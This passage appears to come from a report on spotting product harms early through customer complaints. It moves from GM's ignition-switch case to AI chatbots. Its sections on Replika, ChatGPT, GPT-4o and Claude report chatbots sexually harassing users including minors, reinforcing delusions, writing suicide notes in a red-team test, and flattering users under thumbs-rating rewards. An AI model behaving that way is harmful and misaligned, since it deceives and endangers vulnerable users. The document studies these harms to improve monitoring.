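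GM did not understand the fault until 2013, after an expert working for a plaintiff's lawyer had taken switches apart. It announced a recall ten months later. NHTSA (2014) then fined it $35 million for failing to report the defect within five working days.

### Two kinds of complaint with few words in common

The audit's timeline summarises 38 owner complaints about the recalled models. Eighteen concern stalling or the ignition and use words such as "knee", "key chain", "pothole" and "dealer". The other 20 concern airbags and use words such as "deploy", "frontal", "collision" and "injuring". No summary mentions both problems. The auditors selected and shortened these complaints, so the full texts may overlap somewhat more.

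Eighteen of the 20 airbag complaints mention a death, an injury or a blow to the head. None of the stalling complaints mentions an injury, although one driver hit a kerb.

A topic model would therefore very likely produce two themes, one about airbags and one about stalling. Suppose an analyst graded each complaint by its outcome, with 0 for no injury, 2 for an injury and 3 for a death. The airbag complaints would average 1.85 and the stalling complaints 0. The airbag theme would rank at the top of the list, and the stalling theme would rank at the bottom with complaints about radios.

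Supervision could separate the themes further, because the grades would associate "key" and "knee" more strongly with the harmless theme and "collision" with the severe one.

Descriptions of consequences also reveal little about causes. When manufacturers file a recall, they describe the defect and its safety consequence in separate fields. *The record is part of the task* (2026) examined 16,626 US recall campaigns and found that 39% of the consequence texts were exact copies of another campaign's. A model that learns severity from such wording learns which reports sound dangerous, but many different defects are described in similar terms.

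### Would a careful reader have graded a stall as serious?

Grading complaints by possible harm instead of outcome could have changed the ranking. The Ion owner who complained in September 2003 had the engine stall twice at 65 miles per hour on a freeway. If readers had graded such complaints as serious, the stalling theme would have ranked fairly high even if they knew nothing about the airbags.

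GM's engineers didn't judge stalls that way, according to Valukas. The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, disputes his account and says he omitted documents showing that GM's top management regarded stalling as a safety defect. GM's choice of words partly supports the group. Valukas's *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (2014) records that GM sent dealers a notice in February 2005 that mentioned the potential for a "stall". A bulletin later that year, which also went to NHTSA, left the word out. CNNMoney's *GM deleted references to engines stalling* (2014) quotes the quality manager's explanation that "stall" was a "hot" word that might suggest the need for a recall.

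Such editing would mislead a text model. If severe reports in the training data often contain "stall", the model gives a lower severity to a bulletin that describes a stall as inadvertently turning off the ignition. NHTSA staff told the auditors that some manufacturers write "strange odor" to avoid "fire". An AI company's support staff could do the same when they summarise complaints, so a model should use the customer's own words where possible.

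### Mining car forums for safety defects

In *Vehicle defect discovery from social media* (2012), Abrahams, Jiao and colleagues tested whether software could find safety defects in drivers' online posts. They took 1,500 threads from each of three forums, one each for Honda, Toyota and Chevrolet, choosing those that most often mentioned the 200 most common component keywords in NHTSA's complaint data. Automotive engineering experts labelled each thread as a safety defect, a performance defect or "junk", meaning no manufacturing defect.

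Tone did not help identify safety defects. Threads about them contained slightly more positive words than other threads, 32.6 per thousand compared with 29.7, and about the same number of negative words. One reason is that a general-purpose dictionary counts "light" as positive, even in "brake light". Another is that people also complained angrily about problems that weren't dangerous, such as faulty air conditioning.

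Abrahams and colleagues then looked for "smoke words", which appear in a larger share of safety threads than of other threads. They kept only words that worked for both Honda and Toyota. Safety threads contained 78 of these words per thousand, compared with 55 in the rest. The words also distinguished safety threads on the Chevrolet forum, which had not been used to choose them, though the association was weaker. The chi-square statistic, which rises with both the strength of the association and the sample size, was 379.8 for the 3,000 Honda and Toyota threads and 111.1 for the 1,500 Chevrolet threads.

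These tests don't give the share of safety defects caught or the number of false alarms. The published prediction formula suggests that the share caught would be low. As printed, the formula lowers the predicted risk when a thread has more smoke words, presumably because of a sign error. With the sign corrected, a thread needs about 100 smoke words per thousand to reach a probability of 50%, the paper's cut-off. The average safety thread has 78 per thousand, which gives it a probability of about 30%. So the words would work better for ranking threads than for deciding which ones to ignore. In a follow-up, *An Integrated Text Analytic Framework for Product Defect Discovery*, Abrahams, Fan and colleagues again found that distinctive terms indicated defects and sentiment didn't.

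The labelling guidelines define performance defects as ones unlikely to cause injury or death, and give "a defective ignition switch" and a broken radio as examples. The paper appeared less than two years before the recall, and one of its three forums was for Chevrolet owners. If those owners had described the Cobalt's fault, an expert following the guidelines could well have labelled it a performance defect, and the software would have learned to rank it low.

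The two experts who labelled the Honda and Toyota threads agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.90 across the three labels. They had already reconciled their labels on 1,000 of the 3,000 threads, which inflates the figure, and they could also have agreed on wrong labels if the guidelines were mistaken.

### Would the list have helped?

Grouping complaints by wording would have fixed the coding problem. The complaint filed under headlights and the one filed under engine cooling both describe a knee hitting the keys, and a topic model does not use the codes. Software could also have processed all 9,266 complaints. NHTSA relied on one employee for the first screening, who by 2014 was reading about 330 complaints a day and deciding on each within seconds.

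If the model had flagged the stalls, the warning could have come very early. The first complaint to mention a knee arrived more than ten years before the recall and 23 months before August 2005, when NHTSA began its first special investigation of a fatal Cobalt crash. A single complaint should not set off an alarm, but even a warning in February 2007, when the trooper's report made the link, would have come seven years before the recall. General Motors' *2005-2007 Cobalt/Pursuit/G5 Front Airbag Non-Deployment* (2014), a set of internal slides, lists 23 crashes in which airbags reportedly failed, 16 of them after February 2007.

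But the theme might have been too small for a topic model to find. In its slides, GM counted 28 complaints to NHTSA about Cobalts whose ignition may have switched off while the car was being driven, and 25 about two other car models. Together they make up about 0.6% of the 9,266 complaints, spread over a decade. A topic model with a few dozen themes would probably have merged them with complaints about stalls from other causes, such as bad fuel pumps.

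NHTSA's screening is even stronger evidence against relying on severity alone, because it worked like a crude severity-ranked list. The first screener automatically forwarded most complaints about airbag failures and gave engine problems low priority. From 2013 until the recall, he forwarded 27 of 926 complaints about the affected cars, or 3%, compared with about 10% of complaints in general. Eleven of the 27 alleged that front airbags hadn't opened. Specialists read them and closed them with notes such as "no actionable trend indicated" and "minimal hazard".

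A model that ranked airbag complaints first would have drawn NHTSA's attention to the Cobalt's airbag trend, which the agency had already noticed by March 2007. NHTSA's staff still lacked the fact that connected the trend to the stalls, and a severity ranking by itself would probably have made the cause harder to find.

### Linking themes through the car

The trooper's report shows a more promising way to use the complaints. The trooper started with a severe crash and then looked up what other owners of the same model had complained about, however minor. A developer could automate this by listing, for each severe theme, the minor themes that are unusually common among users of the same product version, even if the themes share no words.

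GM's slides contain the data for a rough check. The rates below divide its counts by the number of cars sold in the United States:

| Model year | Stalling reports | Per 100,000 cars | Airbag failures | Per 100,000 cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 68 | 48 | 11 | 7.8 |
| 2006 | 56 | 24 | 7 | 3.1 |
| 2007 | 11 | 4 | 5 | 2.0 |

Both rates fall with each model year. For the 2008 to 2010 models, GM counted three stalling reports and no airbag failures from this cause. People had more time to report problems with older cars, but two extra years can't explain a stalling rate about eleven times as high.

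The drop also pointed to a design change that GM's records concealed. In 2006, the engineer who had approved the original switch authorised a stiffer one without changing the part number. Investigators therefore believed that every model year had the same switch and, as Valukas explains, spent years confused about why the accident data differed so much.

This check is easier in hindsight. GM's staff compiled the figures up to October 2013, when they already suspected the switch, and picked out stalls that fitted that explanation. Many other minor faults would have been more common in the first Cobalts, so a list of associated themes would have included several false leads. An engineer would still have had to test whether each fault could disable an airbag.

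AI assistants could have a similar fault. Suppose an update makes a chatbot lose the beginning of long conversations. Many users would complain that it forgets things, which a reader would grade as minor. A few might report that it recommended a drug they were allergic to, without realising that it had lost the part of the conversation where they mentioned the allergy. The two kinds of complaint would use words as different as "knee" and "airbag", but both would come from long conversations after the same update. The developer could find that pattern in its logs if it kept them and someone compared the serious complaints with the minor ones.

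## Complaints about Replika and ChatGPT before regulators and courts acted

Replika and ChatGPT have enough dated public complaints to compare with later action by regulators and courts. Replika users complained about unwanted sexual messages for about two years before Italy's data protection authority restricted the app in February 2023. A topic model would probably have found this theme. Months before a wave of lawsuits over ChatGPT users' mental health, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) received a few complaints that the chatbot had reinforced delusions. There were too few for a topic model to form a theme, but anyone who read one would have seen that it was serious.

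### How 154,315 reviews became 800

Replika is a companion chatbot that the US company Luka launched in 2017. Users can set it up as a friend, a mentor or a romantic partner. Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, searched its Google Play reviews for complaints that the chatbot had harassed users sexually:

| Step | Reviews left |
|---|---|
| Collect English reviews from the US store, September 2017 to October 2023 | 154,315 |
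| Remove reviews under 6 or over 68 tokens (words or parts of words) | 102,585 |
| Keep those that a sentiment classifier calls negative | 35,105 |
| Keep those that GPT-3.5 Turbo marks as complaints of harassment | 1,040 |
| Keep those that human readers confirm | 800 |

Two people labelled 500 reviews with almost perfect agreement (kappa 0.994). GPT-4 agreed with them slightly more than GPT-3.5 Turbo did (0.837 against 0.799), but the researchers used the cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo. They checked the reviews it flagged but not the roughly 34,000 others, so the true number is probably higher than 800. The length limit also removed the most detailed reviews, and the sentiment filter may have removed complaints mixed with praise.

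In 177 of the 800 reviews, users said the chatbot carried on after they had objected. Users described unwanted photos in 106 reviews, sexual messages that led to an offer of a paid subscription in 93, and safety features that failed in 85. One user said the chatbot still flirted after they chose the "brother" setting to stop it. Some reviews fit several groups, while 317 gave too little detail to fit any. In 21 reviews, users said they were minors.

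### Lead time for Replika

Namvarpour and colleagues found such complaints from Replika's launch onwards. They surged around September 2022, when Luka let the chatbot send selfies, and peaked at 2.97% of the month's reviews in December 2022, when Luka added erotic selfies from male avatars.

The press reported the complaints in January 2023. Vice's *‘My AI Is Sexually Harassing Me’* (2023) described dozens of one-star reviews, many from that month, and reported that users had been complaining for almost two years. The entry in the OECD's international incident monitor, *Replika AI Companion App Accused of Unsolicited Sexual Advances and Harassment* (2023), is dated 10 January. On 2 February, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka to stop processing the data of users in Italy, and Luka blocked Replika there.

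| When a warning could have come | Before the OECD entry | Before the Italian order |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2021, when complaints began by Vice's account | About 2 years | About 2 years |
| 30 September 2022, after the surge | 102 days | 125 days |
| 31 December 2022, after the peak | 10 days | 33 days |

The fairest estimate is that complaints could have given about four months' warning before the order. Users were already complaining in early 2021, but an alarm depends on a change in complaints, and the clearest change came in September 2022. Complaints peaked just before the press coverage, so publicity is unlikely to have caused the peak.

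Even the four-month figure benefits from hindsight. The researchers knew which harm to look for and gave the language model a definition of it, whereas a topic model would have had to find the subject without help. They also matched the surge to the selfie feature afterwards, using an update log that users had compiled. Luka would have known the feature's release date in advance and could have watched for complaints about it from the first day.

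The choice of end date can also reverse the result. The AI Incident Database gives 18 May 2021 as the estimated date of the harm in its Replika entry. An analyst who mistook this for the date the entry was filed would conclude that an alarm in September 2022 came 16 months late.

### What the Italian regulator relied on

The order on Replika, Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023), begins with tests that journalists had run on the app. It also notes that several reviews in the two main app stores complained of sexually inappropriate content, and it finds that Luka didn't check users' ages and that the chatbot didn't block users who said they were underage. The final decision, Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), traces the case to press reports and the regulator's own preliminary checks. The reviews therefore seem to have supported a case that journalists had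 started.

The Garante announced a fine of €5 million in a press statement of 19 May 2025, *AI*, and Luka has challenged the fine in court. The fine was for processing data without identifying a legal basis, for an inadequate privacy policy and for the missing age checks. The lead time from September 2022 to the final decision would be two and a half years, but most of that was legal procedure, and the fine was not for the problems users had complained about.

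Luka also had better data than the reviews. According to Vice, users could mark any reply as "offensive", so Luka could have compared the number of these marks per thousand messages before and after it introduced selfies. Luka told the Garante in May 2023 that it used these reactions, and short excerpts from the surrounding conversation, to improve its model. Some reviewers complained that voting replies down had changed nothing. The Garante suspended its order in June 2023 on conditions that included a plan for letting users report inappropriate content so that the chatbot wouldn't repeat it.

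### A theme for harassment, but not for children

The reviews would probably have formed a theme. They make up 2.3% of the 35,105 negative reviews, compared with 0.3% for medication advice in the invented company's complaints, and they use distinctive words like "flirting", "sexual" and "selfies". Spread evenly over the 74 months of the study, they come to about 11 a month, or about 130 a year. That is enough to keep their main words under a rule that deletes any term found in fewer than 20 reviews.

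An alarm based on the number of complaints could also have worked. If 11 complaints a month were normal, the standard deviation would be about 3.3, and 21 complaints would be three standard deviations above the average. The true normal level before the surge was probably lower, which would have made the surge easier to detect.

The most severe complaints would have been much harder to separate. The 21 reviews from people who said they were minors averaged about one every three and a half months. They use the same words as the other reviews, so a topic model would have put them in the same theme, and the theme's coefficient would have averaged sexual messages to children with clumsy flirting between a chatbot and an adult. Yet the Garante's case was largely about children. Luka could have caught these complaints more reliably with a simple rule that sent every complaint mentioning both sexual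 content and a young user straight to a person.

### ChatGPT complaints at the FTC

Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’* is based on a year of consumer complaints to the FTC about ChatGPT, 93 in all, which reporters obtained through a freedom-of-information request. Some people couldn't cancel a subscription or had fallen for fake ChatGPT sites. One person had followed ChatGPT's advice on feeding a puppy, and the dog fell ill. Another had burned their skin following its instructions for cleaning a washing machine.

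Gizmodo printed eight complaints, most of them about psychological harm. Four describe someone losing touch with reality:

| Date | State | What the complaint describes |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Utah | ChatGPT advised a woman's delusional son not to take his prescribed medication and told him his parents were dangerous |
| April 2025 | Washington | ChatGPT assured a user over 71 exchanges that they weren't hallucinating, then took it back |
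| April 2025 | Virginia | A user in their early sixties came to believe that assassins were hunting them and didn't sleep for over 24 hours |
| July 2025 | Louisiana | ChatGPT kept a user in a state of delusion for weeks |

Gizmodo couldn't verify these accounts because the FTC had removed identifying details.

By August 2025, OpenAI had acknowledged in a blog post that AI can feel more personal than earlier technology, especially to vulnerable people in distress. On 21 August, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) wrote that reports of "AI psychosis" had gone viral in recent weeks. That month, the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. According to PolitiFact, seven more parties sued in November over suicides and other mental-health emergencies. Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026) reports that eight states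 sued in October 2026, seeking financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards.

| Later event | Time after the Utah complaint | Same harm? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blog post, August 2025 | 5 months | Partly: it concerns distress in general |
| Raine lawsuit, August 2025 | 5 months | No: none of the eight printed complaints mentions suicide |
| Seven lawsuits, November 2025 | 8 months | Partly: they cover several kinds of crisis |
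| Suits by eight states, October 2026 | 19 months | No: they concern children |

So the dates support a lead of about eight months over court action on a roughly similar harm. The 19 months before the state suits shouldn't count as lead time, because every complainant whose age Gizmodo printed was at least 30 and nothing in their complaints would have pointed to children.

Hindsight has a larger effect here than with Replika, because Gizmodo's reporters picked out these ChatGPT complaints when delusions were already in the news. In March 2025, the Utah complaint was one report mixed in with many about subscriptions and scams. The mother sent it to the FTC because she couldn't find a phone number for OpenAI, so the company never received it and couldn't have learned from it.

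The mother was also not the user. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) examined 499 publicly reported incidents and found that most harmed someone other than the user. A complaint form open only to account holders would miss many of these people. Relatives may be the best source of reports about delusions, since the user may not recognise the problem.

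### Four complaints don't make a theme

Three of the four complaints existed by the end of April 2025, early enough that a warning could have helped the people harmed that summer. A topic model couldn't have formed a theme from them, because deleting words found in fewer than 20 complaints would have removed "delusion", "hallucination" and "assassination". Even without that rule, the model would have had few specific words to link the three. The Utah complaint mentions "delusions", the Washington one mentions "derealization", and the Virginia one describes threats, surveillance and a "divine war".

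Several of the printed complaints share the words "emotional", "psychological" and "harm", so a more general theme might have formed around them. It would have grouped the complaints about delusions with one from a Pennsylvania user who reported losing files after ChatGPT falsely promised that human support staff were on their way. That user had dangerously high blood pressure and said the wait had raised it further, so the complaint also deserved attention, but it had a different cause.

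One person could have read all 93 complaints in about six hours, at four minutes each, without a topic model. A language model or a trained reader could also have graded each complaint separately, and the Utah complaint would very likely have received a high grade even if no others resembled it.

Some serious complaints are easy to overlook even when someone reads the whole file. FedScoop (2025) published a set of complaints to the FTC about OpenAI, many pages of which concern billing, deleted accounts and lost access to older models. One complaint describes a Telegram job scam that used "openai" in its web address. Another, which begins with the apology "This may not be the right place for this", is from a parent who talked to ChatGPT after their son's funeral and received a disturbing remark about the sexual assault of a child.

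### Complaints that chatbots help to write

ChatGPT very probably wrote at least part of the Washington complaint, which ends by describing its text as testimony "from within the system itself". Chatbots make it easy to turn a short grievance into a long formal letter, and this can distort a complaint model even when the underlying problem is real.

The wording of the complaints is one problem for a topic model. The Washington complaint uses phrases such as "epistemic gaslighting" and "containment protocol", which few people would choose on their own. Many of the complaints in FedScoop's file have headings, numbered violations and a list of requested remedies, whether they concern a price rise or a threat of violence. A model could easily produce a theme of formal letters that spans all these subjects. Its coefficient would be close to the average severity, and a reviewer could not learn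 from it what had gone wrong. A developer could remove the headings and legal demands before fitting the model, or ask users for two sentences in their own words.

Chatbot-written text in a complaint may also raise its severity grade. A user who felt confused for an hour might send a letter alleging "psychological endangerment". Graders would need to separate what happened from the wording used to describe it, much as Mylius separated the summary of an AI incident from its grade.

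Several complainants also cite a chatbot's statements as proof of their claims. One told the FTC that ChatGPT had admitted it was programmed to deceive users, and another that three versions of ChatGPT had confirmed the theft of their ideas. Chatbots often agree with an accusation if a user presses it, so these statements are poor evidence of what the company did, though they may be evidence of harm to the user. A complainant in North Carolina alleges that OpenAI stole more than 240 ideas and their "soulprint". The complaint would fall under intellectual property if sorted by subject, but the writer ends it by asking for help and saying they feel very alone.

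Making complaints easier to write also affects how many users send. Suppose chatbots make the invented company's users twice as likely to complain about anything. Medication complaints rise from 31 to 62 a week and log-in complaints from 4,410 to 8,820, although the assistant hasn't changed. Every theme's rate per million conversations doubles and sets off its volume alarm, but medication's share of complaints stays at 0.30%. A developer should therefore track both rate and share. If every theme's rate rises at once, users have most likely become more willing to complain in general. If one theme's rate and share both rise, the developer should investigate that theme.

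### Setting harm against exposure

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, propose a way to tell whether an AI system has become more harmful or people are simply using it more. The analyst first writes a precise question that names who is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which event to count and over what period. The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods, and classifies the trend:

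| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per use rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per use falling | Mitigating | Receding |

If the evidence can't settle either direction, the answer is "unclassifiable".

Their main example is the number of conversations in which a US user seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them. Incident databases were little use for counting these conversations. The estimated number of cases in the AI Incident Database rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025, but nearly all of the increase came from two entries that each summarised a whole class of cases. One of these entries was based on a statistic that OpenAI had published about its users.

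Mengesha and colleagues built their estimate from OpenAI's figures. In October 2025, the company said that about 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. Gizmodo reports that ChatGPT has 700 million weekly users, so that would be about a million people a week. The FTC received 93 complaints about ChatGPT in a year, on all subjects combined. One can therefore infer almost nothing about how common such conversations are from a lack of complaints about suicide.

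OpenAI also published how often its models gave undesired responses in tests. From these results, the researchers estimated that 60% of responses were undesired until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. They applied these figures to all chatbots and estimated the number of US users:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
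| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harmful responses per conversation | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

Harm grew, but use grew faster, so the classification is "mitigating". After allowing for uncertainty in the estimates, the probability is 58.6% for "mitigating", 31.6% for "unclassifiable" and 9.8% for "escalating".

Comparing whole years hides what happened in between, a weakness the researchers acknowledge. Their own inputs allow a rough calculation for single weeks. The July figure for users is an interpolation:

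| | January 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US chatbot users per week | 34 million | About 165 million | 243 million |
| Users with signs of suicidal intent (0.15%) | 51,000 | About 250,000 | 365,000 |
| Share of responses that are harmful | 60% | 60% | 8% |
| Harmful cases per week | 31,000 | About 150,000 | 29,000 |

On these assumptions, weekly harm rose almost fivefold by July 2025 and then fell below its starting level. Someone monitoring it that July would have seen harm growing in step with use and no fall in harm per conversation. The reassuring label for 2025 is due entirely to changes after July.

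The figures are weak. OpenAI measured undesired responses on conversations it had chosen because they were challenging, so the rates for ordinary conversations were probably lower. The estimate for early 2024 relies on results for a model that OpenAI hadn't released by then. The calculation also treats companion apps, which are popular with teenagers, the same as ChatGPT, although they may respond quite differently.

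ChatGPT's growth alone would distort a raw count of complaints. ChatGPT had about 300 million weekly users in January 2025 and 850 million in December, so a rise from three complaints about delusions to eight over that time wouldn't show that the risk had increased. Mengesha and colleagues say their method won't identify new kinds of harm, because the analyst has to name the harm first. An analyst could find new harms to name by reading complaints.

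### Twenty reports to OpenAI, one reply

A complaint can give early warning only if someone at the company acts on it. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested this in September 2025 and published the result as *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. Its researchers set up a ChatGPT account for an invented 13-year-old girl in Dublin and held two conversations with GPT-5, one about suicide and self-harm and one about eating disorders. When the chatbot did not readily answer, they sometimes added that the request was for a presentation. ChatGPT produced fictional suicide notes and plans for very low-calorie diets.

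The next day, they reported the 20 most harmful responses one at a time through OpenAI's web form for users in the European Union. They then watched the girl's inbox for two weeks. OpenAI replied once, after seven days, without identifying which report it was answering or saying whether it would fix the problem. CCDH's account includes no comment from OpenAI.

The result is troubling, but 19 unanswered reports out of 20 is weaker evidence than it may seem. If the reports had been independent, one reply in 20 would be consistent with a true reply rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 25%. They weren't independent, because all 20 came from one account on one day and concerned two conversations, so OpenAI's staff or software may have treated them as a single case. The test also measured only replies, which don't show whether anyone read the reports or acted on them. A company could reply automatically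 and fix nothing, or fix a fault without replying.

A more informative test would use many accounts, each reporting one response, and repeat the same prompts a month later to see whether the chatbot's behaviour had changed. OpenAI could investigate this more easily by recording when each report arrived, when a person first read it and what that person did next. Those dates would also show how much of any lead time the company loses while a complaint waits to be read.

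## Harmful behaviour that users approve of: GPT-4o and Claude

Complaints won't alert a company to harm that users enjoy, however quickly it reads them. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered people, partly because users who tested it beforehand had liked it. Public complaints exposed the fault within days. In a later study of Anthropic's Claude, users gave higher ratings to conversations that could mislead them than to ordinary ones. Both cases suggest that the number of complaints about a harm depends heavily on whether the person harmed can see it, and ranking by severity doesn't correct for that.

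### The GPT-4o update

GPT-4o was the model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI explained what went wrong with it in a short post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and in a longer one on 2 May 2025, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, software scores them using several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and fresher data.

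Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Sycophancy is a model's habit of seeking approval through flattery and agreement, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* links it to models that exploit quirks in their human evaluators. The new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, which OpenAI recognised as a possible risk to mental health.

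The update generally did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations before release. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares them with everyone else on measures such as thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but no test before launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' ratings than to the testers' unease and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

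| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | Finished releasing it |
| Sunday 27 April | Concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable and changed the model's instructions late that night |
| Monday 28 April | Began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |

Meanwhile, users posted examples of the new behaviour. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness. ChatGPT supplied them. By 30 April, several journalists who wanted to cover the story had contacted Willison (2025), a programmer who writes a daily blog.

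Users' complaints revealed this problem, but their ratings did not. A rating records whether someone liked an answer, while people who post in public can object to an answer that its recipient would like. For example, the user who posted about hunger wasn't ill, but someone with an eating disorder might have given the same reply a thumbs-up.

The episode is weaker evidence that complaints would expose a rarer harm. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, and flattery is easy to recognise in ordinary conversations about work or cooking. If the model had flattered only people in a crisis, far fewer bystanders would have seen it. OpenAI says it spent the weekend monitoring early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, but does not say how much the public posts influenced its decision.

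OpenAI may also have responded to complaints more slowly than the dates suggest. According to Techyes' *Openai chatgpt sycophancy update what went wrong*, users had noticed constant agreement "in recent weeks", and Rolling Stone had spoken to people whose relatives developed delusions involving ChatGPT before the April update. If earlier versions had a milder form of the same fault, OpenAI took weeks to respond to complaints about it.

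Training a model on thumbs ratings also makes those ratings less useful as a warning. It removes behaviour that users dislike but keeps harmful behaviour that they like, so the remaining faults are increasingly ones that ratings can't reveal. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, as OpenAI points out, but users can also give a thumbs-up to a faulty response.

### What Claude's users liked and what they regretted

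Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations in which Claude might weaken a person's own judgement. They defined three forms of this:

- Reality distortion leaves the user with false beliefs, for example because Claude confirms that a neighbour is spying on them.
- Value-judgement distortion replaces the user's own sense of right and wrong, for example because Claude declares a partner "toxic" and the user accepts the verdict.
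- Action distortion leads the user to act against their own values, for example by sending a break-up message that Claude wrote.

The researchers took about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model discarded clearly irrelevant ones, such as most coding help, and kept 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then graded each conversation's potential to cause each distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe, whether or not the distortion occurred. For moderate and severe cases, the model also looked for signs of actual distortion, such as a user who had acted on a false belief or regretted sending a message.

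To find out what users thought of such conversations, Sharma and colleagues ran the same classification on 563,612 conversations that users rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Users gave 79.8% of these a thumbs-up, and the study used that rate as its baseline.

| Distortion | Severe potential | Signs of actual distortion | Ratings where potential was moderate or severe | Ratings where distortion was actual |
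|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 | Above baseline | Above baseline |
| Value judgement | 1 in 2,100 | None found | Above baseline | Below baseline |
| Action | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 | Above baseline | Below baseline |

The middle two columns give rates in the December sample, and the last two come from the rated conversations. Anthropic estimates that between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations show mild potential for each form.

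For complaints, the most important distinction is between actual reality distortion and actual action distortion. Users who had sent Claude's messages to partners or relatives often regretted it, and wrote things like "it wasn't me". Users who had adopted false beliefs mostly kept believing them, even after ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators, and some thanked Claude. Both groups suffered losses, but users who still held the false beliefs saw no reason to complain.

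The evidence for value judgements is much weaker. Sharma and colleagues found no actual cases in the December sample, and no confirmed examples to check that part of their classifier against. The low ratings for this form may therefore come from very few conversations, or from misclassified ones. They compared the model's grades with a person's on 50 conversations, both for potential distortion and for amplifying circumstances such as emotional dependence. The grades matched exactly 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time.

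Timing could also explain part of the high ratings. Users gave a thumbs-up to 75.7% of rated conversations in October 2024 and 83.7% a year later. Potentially distorting conversations became more common over the same period, especially after May 2025, so they come disproportionately from months when ratings were higher overall. From June to October 2025, the overall thumbs-up rate averaged 82.9%, about three points above the baseline, so a gap of that size could arise even if users had no preference for these conversations. However, timing can't explain why ratings for actual action distortion fell below the baseline, since it would have pushed them up.

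Even if users had shown no preference, the result would be a problem for a complaint model. Users who disliked being misled, and could tell when it was happening, should have given clearly lower ratings.

### How many complaints a harm produces

A simple model describes the problem:

expected complaints = users harmed × chance that a harmed user complains

The chance that a user complains about a harm depends on whether they notice it, connect it with the assistant and report it somewhere the company looks. Claude's users with false beliefs did not notice the harm, and the hypothetical patient would notice the bleed but not link it to the chatbot's advice.

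The last step can fail because of how a company designs its feedback buttons. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), participants readily used the thumbs buttons to report unhelpful answers. When the scenario seemed more serious, some at first skipped the buttons and looked for another way to report it, especially if they thought the buttons only recorded votes. Some products in the study had a separate route for legal problems. A developer who fits a model only to thumbs-down comments could therefore miss the more serious reports.

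Few users give feedback even on ordinary answers. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) found that users of a chat tool for software developers rated about 2% of their conversations. Suppose 2% of users affected by a minor fault complain, but only 0.2% of those affected by a grave harm do, because most don't recognise it:

| | Minor fault | Grave harm |
|---|---|---|
| Users harmed each week | 10,000 | 500 |
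| Chance of complaining | 2% | 0.2% |
| Expected complaints each week | 200 | 1 |
| Average time to reach 20 complaints | Less than a day | 20 weeks |

The minor fault affects 20 times as many people as the grave harm but produces 200 times as many complaints. If the software deletes words that appear in fewer than 20 complaints, words specific to the grave harm will take about 20 weeks to reach that limit, even if every complaint about the harm uses them. Complaints arrive at random, so the wait could easily be from 12 to 30 weeks. If the harm affects different people each week, it will have reached 10,000 of them after 20 weeks.

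An alarm for rising volume wouldn't help much. If the number of people harmed doubled, the company would expect two complaints a week instead of one. But even if nothing had changed, it would receive two or more in about a quarter of weeks and none in 37%.

Readers who grade a random 500 of the invented company's 10,460 complaints each week would also see a complaint about the grave harm only once every 21 weeks on average.

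### Why severity weights can't fill the gap

Suppose the company ranks themes by adding up their complaints, with a weight of 1 for each minor complaint and 100 for each critical one. The minor fault, with 200 complaints, scores 200, and the grave harm, with one, scores 100. Raising the critical weight to 1,000 would put the grave harm first in weeks when someone complains about it, but in other weeks it would still score zero.

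Ranking themes by average severity keeps mild complaints from outranking severe ones just because they are more common, but a theme still needs enough complaints to form. The average may also be too low, because people who complain have noticed the problem, and many will have noticed it in time, like the user whose pharmacist caught the mistake about ibuprofen. Those who suffered the worst effects may be too ill to write.

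A severity weight also doesn't measure how many harmed users never complained. Suppose 500 users a week damage a relationship by sending a message the assistant wrote, and another 500 damage one because the assistant convinced them of a conspiracy theory. If 1% of the first group and 0.1% of the second complain, the company receives five complaints a week about messages and one every two weeks about conspiracy theories. People reading the complaints would probably grade both harms as equally severe, but they couldn't tell from the complaints that the harms were equally common.

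### Reweighting the complaints

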